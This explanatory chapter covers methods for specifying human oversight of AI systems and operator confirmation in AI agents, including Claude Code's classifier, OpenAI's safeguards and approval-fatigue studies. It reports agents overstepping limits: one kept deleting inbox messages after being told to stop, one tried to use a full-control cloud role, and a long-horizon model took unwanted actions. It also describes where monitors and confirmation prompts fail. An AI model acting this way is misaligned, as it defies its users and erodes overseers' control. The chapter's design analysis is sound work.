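Mao and colleagues write the steps as *P* = *C* × *T* × *S*, *R* = *A* × *I* × *H*, *G* = *P* × *R* and *HOR* = *f*(*G*). The multiplication sign means combining descriptions, not arithmetic. *S* and *H* are the added factors, *G* is the set of gaps, and *f* is the method that turns gaps into human oversight requirements.

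With two levels each of control and transparency, there are four basic patterns:

| | People can follow the reasoning | People can't follow the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **People can intervene often** | Co-generation, such as an interactive writing assistant | Blind steering, such as a recommendation tool that users keep adjusting without knowing how it works |
| **People can seldom intervene** | Review and approve, such as a report that a person checks once it is finished | Autonomous generation, such as automatic summaries with no checks along the way |

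The method has five common human roles: operator, reviewer, coordinator, maintainer and auditor. Pairing them with the four patterns gives a table of 20 typical gaps. For example, a reviewer in a blind-steering system has an "informational gap" because she has to approve results without enough information to judge them.

### The contract-review assistant

Mao and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical AI assistant at a corporate law firm. It reads a draft contract, flags risky clauses and proposes revisions. A paralegal reviews the suggestions and submits them to a senior lawyer, who oversees the whole process.

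The assistant works through the contract largely by itself, so control frequency is low. Transparency is also low, because its suggestions sound plausible but are hard to trace to a legal rule or precedent. The analyst rates sensitivity as high, since a small mistake could be expensive. Together, these ratings fit the autonomous generation pattern.

Both the paralegal and the senior lawyer have supervisory authority. The paralegal is a reviewer because she approves or modifies suggestions, while the senior lawyer is a coordinator because she monitors the process and rarely intervenes. The paralegal has an "accountability gap" because she is formally responsible for approving revisions that she can check only for surface plausibility. The senior lawyer has an "ownership gap" because several people share responsibility for the result and nobody clearly claims it.

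For the last step, the example uses *goal-oriented requirements engineering*. This takes a goal model further, as the analyst assigns each smaller goal to a person or system, looks for obstacles and writes requirements to overcome them. The main goal here is that people review and approve the revisions on the basis of transparent and traceable evidence. The paralegal has to validate each revision, and the assistant has to supply the explanations and sources. The obstacles are that the paralegal can't see the assistant's reasoning and that the assistant may not keep track of its evidence. Four requirements follow, shortened here:

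- The assistant shall display sources, confidence indicators and a short summary of its reasoning for each suggestion.
- The paralegal shall verify that adequate evidence and justification support each change before approving it.
- The assistant shall keep detailed logs of its reasoning steps and sources.
- The senior lawyer shall periodically audit the logs against the firm's legal and traceability standards.

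The method's main strength is that it pairs each person's duty with a software requirement that makes the duty possible. If a firm added the paralegal's duty to her job description without requiring the assistant to show its evidence, she would have to verify evidence she couldn't see.

But "adequate" and "periodically" would fail NASA's checklist, and none of the four requirements sets a time, a workload or a pass mark. A paralegal who glances at each source for two seconds could claim to have verified it. The reasoning summaries could also make her trust the assistant too much, as explanations did in the experiments Green cited. The audit requirement doesn't close the ownership gap either, because it doesn't specify who is responsible for a bad clause or what happens when the senior lawyer finds one.

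Analysts also need to use the table of typical gaps with care. Its entry for a reviewer of autonomous generation describes someone with no authority to modify the results, but this paralegal has that authority. She lacks evidence, which is closer to the informational gap under blind steering. An analyst who relied on the table might give her more authority without providing the evidence she needs.

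### How the method performed

Mao and colleagues tested the method with 24 people: 17 computer science students, three software engineers, two quantitative analysts and two early-career researchers. Each participant analysed two invented hospital systems, one with ordinary goal-oriented requirements engineering and the other with the gap analysis added. Two experts who didn't know which method had produced which requirements scored the results from 1 to 5, first independently and then by consensus.

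| Quality item | Ordinary method | With gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Process traceability (the reasoning from analysis to requirement is explicit) | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Feasibility | 3.75 | 3.96 |
| Representational traceability (the document links roles, gaps and requirements) | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Conformance to the expected format | 4.21 | 4.58 |
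| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The new method had the higher mean on six of the seven items and took only about a minute and a half longer on average. Completeness hardly changed, so although the participants produced tidier requirements, there is little reason to think that they noticed more of what the hospitals needed.

Participants preferred the new method, rating its overall effectiveness at 4.33 out of 5. They gave this rating by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement that the method was better, and that wording may have encouraged agreement. In the procedure Mao and colleagues describe, everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may have helped with the second task.

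Most participants were students, and no company has tried the method on a real project. The study also left out managers, deadlines and office politics. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that these can shift blame onto a reviewer no matter how clear the documents are. Finally, the experts judged the requirements on paper, and nobody built the systems and counted how many errors their overseers caught.

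### Working back from the harm

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) starts with the harm an organisation wants to prevent and works back to requirements. The safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems such as aircraft, where parts that work properly can still combine to cause an accident. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that the analysis can include training, human oversight and government regulation as well as technical controls.

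In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. One, under development in the Netherlands, predicts sepsis in premature babies before doctors suspect it, so that testing can start early. A clinician makes the final decision. The steps below are STPA's, but the entries for the sepsis tool are illustrations and don't come from the paper's analysis.

1. **Identify losses and hazards.** A *loss* is damage to something that a stakeholder values, such as a baby's health. A *hazard* is a state that could lead to it, such as a baby with developing sepsis going untested. The analyst also marks out what the hospital can control.
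2. **Draw the control diagram.** The clinician is a *controller*, and the baby's care is the process she controls. Ordering a test is a *control action*. The tool's warnings and the baby's vital signs are *feedback*. The diagram also includes what the clinician believes about the situation, since she acts on that belief.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers how each action could lead to a hazard if someone takes it, fails to take it or takes it at the wrong time. One entry might be that the clinician doesn't order a test after a correct warning during a shift change, which leaves a baby with sepsis untested.
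4. **Explain how each could happen.** The outgoing clinician may assume that her colleague has seen the warning. Or the clinician may take the tool's silence to mean low risk when its data feed has in fact stopped.

These explanations lead to requirements such as "The outgoing clinician shall read out every open warning at handover" and "The tool shall display a fault message within five minutes of losing a baby's data." Mao and colleagues' basic dimensions would be less likely to produce either requirement. They don't include timing, and they concentrate on outputs that a person reviews, but there is no output to review when the tool loses a baby's data.

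Rismani and colleagues found that STPA's main concepts and steps work for AI but need adapting to opaque models and complex outputs. People also disagree about which outcomes of an AI system count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is harmful. The work also takes time. For an automated insulin system, one member of the team met two researchers every month for eight months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* likewise describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is why engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake.

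A quicker technique within STPA is to invert a hazard to get a constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the example that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". If they fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Oversight designed for last year's model may not suit its replacement. But nobody can check a condition at all times, so an organisation would need a definite trigger for checks. For example, it could retest its reviewers whenever the supplier updates the model.

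### The template from the Dagstuhl seminar

Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight as a feedback loop. Their framework came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It separates the *task layer*, where people and the AI do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people watch over that work. Each layer has its own task, technology, people and organisation. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effects.

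The template has the organisation describe both layers and then each stage of the loop, including the signals overseers receive, their authority and the route for passing on problems. In the hiring example, an AI system scores recorded interviews. It first transcribes what applicants say, and poor audio or an unfamiliar accent can cause transcription errors that lower the score. The completed template divides the oversight between three people:

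| | Hiring manager | Technician | Compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitors** | Audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Changes in scores between groups of applicants over time | Reported problems that may be unfair |
| **Can intervene by** | Ignoring the score and assessing the applicant herself | Warning the other two or stopping the scoring | Stopping the scoring and proposing a solution |

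Setting this out shows that the hiring manager can't see patterns across groups and needs a way to reach someone who can. It also shows that her roles conflict, because she oversees the same scores she uses to do her job.

The entry on decisions is less helpful because it leaves all three overseers to rely on their training, duties and discretion, and gives no transcription error rate at which the manager must set the score aside. The template has a place for decision thresholds, but an organisation can complete the template without setting any. Gaube and colleagues also wrote the four example cases, so these show that the template works for people who helped design it.

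### What overseeing is like for experienced graders

An oversight role that looks sound in a diagram or template can still be a bad job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. Two groups of three came from computer science and two from psychology. Each group had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The groups then discussed what they needed and, in a second session, designed an interface on paper.

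Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient, because they were still doing all the original grading as well as the comparison. Some felt frustrated, bored or useless. On reflection, they preferred to check a selection, such as answers given zero or full marks, where they expected more mistakes, or answers from students whom a harsh mark would cause to fail. Some also suggested choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which would make the work more pleasant, but there is no reason to expect the AI's errors to be in those answers.

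The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people. Faas and colleagues derived 12 considerations for designers by combining these needs with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

Several requirements concern the interface. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because the buttons drew them back into grading. Leaving them out makes sense where checking a selection of answers is enough, but a law firm or benefits agency that needs a human decision on every case can't do so. Participants also wanted to start with the answers about which the AI was least confident. An organisation that reviews answers in this order should also check a random sample, or nobody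 will see the mistakes the AI makes confidently.

Workload depends on how people understand the job as well as on the number of cases. Some participants felt so responsible for errors that they were willing to finish the checking in their free time. This wouldn't show up on a roster, so an employer has to state which outputs the overseer should check and must itself accept responsibility for the rest.

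The findings on job quality suggest giving overseers varied cases, feedback on what their interventions achieved, and colleagues to talk to. One participant, who set out to keep AI errors from causing students to fail, had a better experience than the rest of the group. But improving job quality can conflict with good oversight. Some participants wanted the AI to seem like a colleague, and one group drew it as a dancing penguin. An AI designed this way might be more pleasant to work with, but people could also trust it too much.

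Faas and colleagues collected experiences and designs in the workshops but did not test whether the new interfaces helped people catch more errors. The workshops also had only 12 participants and a task that wasn't urgent, so they don't prove that any of the designs work.

### Turning "a human reviews the output" into a requirement

The law firm can now replace "a human reviews the output" with a requirement it can check. The eight-part form below synthesizes these works and is not a published standard. The numbers are invented, and the right-hand column shows which parts the literature supports and which the synthesis adds.

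| Part | Requirement at the law firm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Named role | The paralegal assigned to a contract shall accept, change or reject each suggestion before it enters the draft. | Gaube and colleagues call for explicit assignment, and Mao and colleagues derive the role |
| Authority | The review system shall let the paralegal change or reject a suggestion without a second signature. | Causal power, from Sterz and colleagues |
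| Information shown | The assistant shall show the original clause, the suggested clause and the passage it cites on one screen. | Mao and colleagues require sources. The single screen is an addition |
| Time per case | The team manager shall schedule at least 6 minutes for each suggestion. | Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as an obstacle. The minimum is an addition |
| Training | Before her first live review, the paralegal shall review 50 old suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and then see the right answers. | Sterz and colleagues cite research in favour of practising on system errors. The numbers are an addition |
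| Workload limit | The review system shall send each paralegal no more than 50 suggestions a day. | Faas and colleagues warn of overload. The limit is an addition |
| Escalation path | The paralegal shall pass any suggestion she can't settle in 12 minutes to the senior lawyer. The senior lawyer shall decide within one working day. | The template by Gaube and colleagues includes escalation. The deadlines are an addition |
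| Planted errors | Each quarter, the senior lawyer shall plant 20 wrong suggestions in the paralegal's ordinary work. The paralegal shall correct, reject or escalate at least 18. | An addition. The nearest support is the research on training with errors |

The parts have to be consistent. The firm gets the six-minute figure by timing careful reviews, as the benefits agency did. At six minutes each, a paralegal with five hours a day for reviewing can handle 50 suggestions, which is the workload limit.

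The last requirement tests whether the other seven have any effect. Over 60 working days, the paralegal sees about 3,000 suggestions, so the 20 planted ones make up less than 1 per cent. That makes the test more realistic than a separate exam in which half the suggestions are wrong.

Twenty errors are still a small sample. If all the planted errors are equally hard to spot, a paralegal who catches 95 per cent of errors in the long run will pass about 92 per cent of the time, and one who catches only 80 per cent will pass about one time in five. If the firm combines the results from four quarters and requires 72 out of 80, the weaker paralegal's chance of passing falls to about 1 per cent.

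A paralegal could also pass by rejecting everything, so the firm needs a limit on wrongful rejections. Suppose 5 per cent of the assistant's suggestions are wrong and she catches 90 per cent of those. By the formula for reviewers who add errors, she does more good than harm only if she overturns fewer than 4.7 per cent of the correct suggestions. The senior lawyer can check this by re-examining 100 ordinary suggestions a quarter, of which about 95 should be correct, and allowing no more than four wrongful rejections.

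Planting errors carries risks. A planted error that goes unnoticed could end up in a signed contract, so the review system has to block any contract that still contains one. The senior lawyer may also invent errors that are easier to spot than the assistant's real ones, which is a reason to reuse errors it has made. The firm should also tell paralegals about the test, because people who discover it by accident may feel that their employer is trying to trap them.

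If one paralegal fails, she may need more training or fewer contracts. If most of them fail, the fault probably lies in the interface, the time allowed or the assistant, and the firm should change those before blaming anyone. Otherwise the firm could use the test as a new way to make the reviewer a moral crumple zone.

The table omits fitting intentions because no auditor can check a requirement like "The paralegal shall care about accuracy." Sterz and colleagues found little about intentions in the AI Act either. The firm can, however, remove a reason not to care by setting a requirement for itself: "The firm shall not set targets or pay bonuses for the number of suggestions a paralegal accepts."

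## From 2025: Operator confirmation in AI agents

An *AI agent* pursues a task through many actions, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Unlike suggested edits to a contract, which change nothing until the paralegal accepts them, these actions take effect long before there is a finished result to review. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop. It may read 60 files, edit a dozen, install a package, run the tests repeatedly, and send the new version to a server. Most of these actions are trivial, but one or two could take the shop offline.

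Operator confirmation requires designers to choose which actions an agent should stop for, because approving every action takes too much of the user's time, and without any stops the user learns about mistakes only afterwards. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the final result, which is too late to stop an email from going to the wrong person.

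### Asking before purchases, messages and deletions

In January 2025 the AI company OpenAI released an agent that uses a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Confusingly, the product is called Operator, the word that otherwise means the person in charge of a system. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a document on the product's risks and safeguards, the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. The card and the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, describe four kinds of safeguard:

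- The agent refuses some tasks, such as banking transactions and trading in shares.
- It hands control to the user when a site needs a password or payment details.
- It asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, sends an email or deletes a calendar event.
- On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page.

Watch mode can check that someone is present, but not that they are paying attention. The safety operator in Tempe was in her seat throughout, but she was not paying attention before the crash.

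OpenAI first ran the agent without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The company reports that safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent. That figure presumably depends on users noticing the mistake when the agent asks them to confirm.

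Confirmation also helps only if the agent asks for it. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked in 92 per cent of the cases that required confirmation, a measure called *recall*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a recall of 91 per cent for the successor product, though OpenAI considers this figure an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For critical actions, such as completing a payment or changing who can open a document, recall was between 99.9 and 100 per cent. All of these figures are OpenAI's own. If a task needs ten ordinary confirmations and the agent has an independent 92 per cent chance of asking for each, it will ask for all ten only about 43 per cent of the time.

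Recall is below 100 per cent because the request for confirmation comes from the model, which OpenAI trained to ask. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told a different agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. An instruction to ask is weaker than a control outside the model that blocks the action until someone answers.

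### Rules, plans, workspaces and a classifier

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has such a barrier. The program around the model checks each action before it runs. A user or organisation can write rules that allow an action, deny it or require a confirmation prompt, and the rules can refer to particular commands, folders or websites.

Users can also have the agent present a plan for them to approve or reject before it starts work. They can also confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a restricted workspace that keeps its actions away from the rest of the computer and the network. A sandbox protects users even when they aren't watching the agent, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network don't work inside it.

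Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a further design, in which a *classifier*, a separate use of an AI model, takes over most approvals:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because version control keeps the earlier versions and the user can review the changes.
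3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and web requests. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines whatever the fast check has flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* explains that this feature gives the final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

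### Who sets the defaults

Most people never change a default, so whoever sets it largely decides how much oversight takes place.

| Setting | Who sets the default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions OpenAI's agents confirm, and where they need supervision | The developer, through training and product design | Mainly the developer, though a user can pause or stop the agent at any time |
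| The mode in which a Claude Code session starts | The developer | The deploying organisation for all its staff, or the user |
| Actions that the classifier never approves, such as sending secrets outside | The developer | The deploying organisation can add more |
| Standing permission for a particular command | Nobody, until someone writes a rule | The user or the deploying organisation |
| Whether staff can use auto mode at all | The developer makes it available | The deploying organisation can turn it off |

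Claude Code used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Large organisations had to opt in at first. An October update extended the new default to most of Anthropic's other Claude apps.

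At a small company that had never changed the setting, this moved developers from in the loop to on the loop for most commands, and no one there needed to know except whoever read the on-screen notice. An employer that has assigned someone to approve an agent's actions should therefore set the mode explicitly, because a software update may otherwise eliminate that role.

### Choices behind a confirmation prompt

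Reversibility is the obvious basis for sorting actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that stopped only for irreversible actions would stop about once in a task of 150 actions. However, an AI model classified the actions from limited context, and an average over so many customers is a poor guide to any one of them.

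The reach of an action matters too. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may reveal trade secrets, and deleting it later doesn't help if someone has copied it. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks whether the destination is public before it decides. Cost is easier to handle with a fixed limit, such as requiring confirmation for any purchase above £20. The total needs a limit as well, since an agent could make 40 purchases of £19.

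Users set similar limits themselves when the product doesn't. Interviewees in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) required confirmation for sensitive tasks and stepped in when an operation looked risky. One kept agents away from sensitive business documents.

Operator confirmation also depends on what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script. A better prompt might read, "Run a setup script. It will replace 212 files in the shared folder, and there is no backup." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026),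 a study of software practitioners, likewise recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. Its participants also complained of agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked, so the prompt should state which part of the request the action serves.

An approval can cover one action, a session or all future sessions. Standing approval saves time, but it also applies in situations the person didn't have in mind when she gave it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything, for example by allowing any Python program. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside.

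The designer also has to decide what an agent does when nobody answers a confirmation request. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an agent that waits is at level 5, and one that goes ahead after a delay is at level 6. Claude Code ends the task if the classifier keeps blocking actions and no person is available. According to the AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's agent can in some cases go ahead if the user doesn't give the feedback it has requested. The rule for silence should depend on the action. Going ahead is harmless if the question was about which font the user prefers, but an agent should treat silence as a refusal when the action is irreversible.

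Finally, the user may not have the authority to approve an agent's action. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full control over the company's cloud account. The classifier stopped it. With an ordinary prompt, the employee could have approved the action without the authority to grant such access. A product can send prompts about shared systems to the people responsible for those systems, but they will know less about the task and take longer to reply.

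### What 150 prompts cost

Suppose the developer at the online shop gets 150 prompts in an afternoon and spends ten seconds on each, for a total of 25 minutes. She then writes rules that allow the agent to read project files, edit them and run the tests. These rules cover 120 of the prompts, and the other 30 take her five minutes.

Under the rules, she could miss a harmful action among the 120 she no longer sees. Suppose one of the tests begins by emptying the database, and a wrong setting points it at the shop's live orders. Allowing the agent to run tests looked safe, but the rule lets it delete the orders without a prompt. Her protection now depends on how well she foresaw such cases when she wrote the rule, and on whether the shop has a backup, instead of on her attention at the moment of the action.

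Whether she is better off depends on which actions the rules remove from her view. Let *a* be the share of harmful actions she catches when she sees all 150 prompts, *b* the share she catches among those she sees when there are only 30, and *s* the share of harmful actions that still reach her. Rules that only allow things increase the number of harmful actions she catches if

*s* × *b* > *a*.

Suppose the operator catches 15 per cent of the harmful actions she is prompted about when she rushes through 150 prompts, and 40 per cent when she has 30. If the rules are well chosen and 90 per cent of harmful actions still produce a prompt, she catches 36 per cent of all harmful actions. If the rules are as likely to cover a harmful action as a harmless one, only 20 per cent still produce a prompt, and she catches 8 per cent. Either way, she saves 20 minutes. She could spend some of that time on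 the remaining prompts. At 30 seconds each, they would take 15 minutes, ten fewer than before.

### What approval rates can and can't show

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention to each request when a person must approve many. The usual evidence is that people approve nearly everything. Anthropic reported in its engineering post on auto mode that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent.

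Such a figure is weak evidence by itself, because if 1 prompt in 100 concerns something harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent. Anthropic adds a more informative comparison: users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't click through everything. But a person can reject a plan because she would prefer a different approach, and that reason seldom applies to a single command.

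Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in.

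That reading is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). An experienced user who interrupts a slow agent may be watching closely or simply impatient.

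The independent evidence comes mainly from asking developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of programming agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Users who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were not significantly less likely to do this (61 per cent) than the rest (67 per cent). Code review can't replace close review of actions, because an agent can read a password or delete a file without leaving any trace in the finished code.

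Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts. Knowing about automation bias similarly does little to protect people from it.

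The survey relies on self-reported habits, and its participants aren't representative of developers in general. It also can't distinguish fatigue from a sound judgement that an action is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver, so a product shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

### Testing people with dangerous actions

To test whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them programming work in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers blocked the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

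The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of fatigue than any approval rate. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

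The company that ran the study sells the classifier, and its testers were not risking their own projects. A developer who could lose a month of her own work might read commands more carefully. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas agents' real mistakes often look like sensible problem-solving. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

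The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Yan ran an independent experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, bookings and a trip to the airport. It attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"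 for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Having participants write rules reduced the number of prompts but gave weaker protection than asking them about every action. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. It is unclear why the rule-writers were more lenient, but they may have felt that any action still reaching them was probably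 acceptable because they had set the rules themselves.

In the group with the AI reviewer, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Better detection would therefore have made no difference. Seeing 10 prompts instead of 18 didn't visibly make people stricter, though a day of 18 actions is too short to produce much fatigue. Some approvals were probably genuine choices. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which few travellers would count as harm.

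### The dispute over frequent confirmation

Supporters of frequent confirmation hold that a person should keep authority over what is done in her name. Only she knows what she agreed to, and automated approval is weakest at judging this. When Anthropic examined its classifier's misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. With a confirmation prompt, the user could have said whether she had.

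Supporters of confirmation prompts can also argue that a low catch rate is evidence against today's prompts, which often show a bare command, but doesn't show how people would do with clear ones. Removing the prompt can create a responsibility gap if, for example, a developer never sees the action that deletes a shop's orders. Companies gain from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in organisations submit about 25 per cent more code changes, which is a good reason to want independent tests of Anthropic's safety claims.

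The argument for fewer confirmation prompts, combined with firmer limits and monitoring, starts from the fact that operators have limited attention. An operator who approves her sixtieth command without reading it has authority in name only. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she has causal power but lacks epistemic access and, by then, has little self-control. She may also be blamed for whatever she approved, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

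Frequent prompts also lead people to turn prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links automatic approval to 80 of its 290 reports. So for many users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all. A sandbox or a hard denial works as well on the five-hundredth action as on the first, even while the user is asleep. On these grounds, Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene, rather than require human approval of every action.

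Long runs of prompts clearly wear people down, which supports the case for fewer prompts. But Anthropic's testers caught only 17 per cent of dangerous commands even when they were fresh, and Yan's participants were no stricter with fewer prompts. With the testers' figures in the inequality for the developer's rules (*a* at 13.6 per cent and *b* at 17), at least 80 per cent of harmful actions would still have to reach her for the rules to break even. There is little evidence so far that people will read the remaining prompts properly, so the case for fewer prompts has to rest on the limits and the monitoring.

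The two sides disagree less about extreme cases. Hardly anyone wants a prompt for every file an agent reads, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They differ over actions in between, such as installing a package or messaging a colleague. A good trial would randomly assign developers to see many prompts or few, and to see either the bare command or a plain description of its effects. The developers would work on their own projects with harmless test prompts mixed in, and the researchers would also have to count the good actions that developers refused.

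About 65 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues asked wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check in when their instructions were ambiguous. A list of dangerous commands can't meet the second request, because the agent has to recognise that it doesn't know what the user means. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

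### From single actions to sequences

When each prompt covers only one action, even a careful user can approve every step of a long task without seeing that the steps together lead to something she would never have accepted. In 2026, agents at more than one company exceeded their authorised limits. The October practices from NIST and two security agencies address incidents of this kind.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company changed its oversight after a model built to work by itself for very long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use. The company's existing tests hadn't revealed the problem. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

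OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on, and reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It then restored limited access, and wrote in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. These are the company's own judgements, and it gave no catch rate or false alarm rate.

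The user is now on the loop for individual actions and in the loop for alerts. She should get far fewer alerts than she would have had prompts, but each one takes more effort, because she may have to make sense of hours of work she didn't watch. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 58 per cent already found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. False alarms could wear her down as prompts do. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less.
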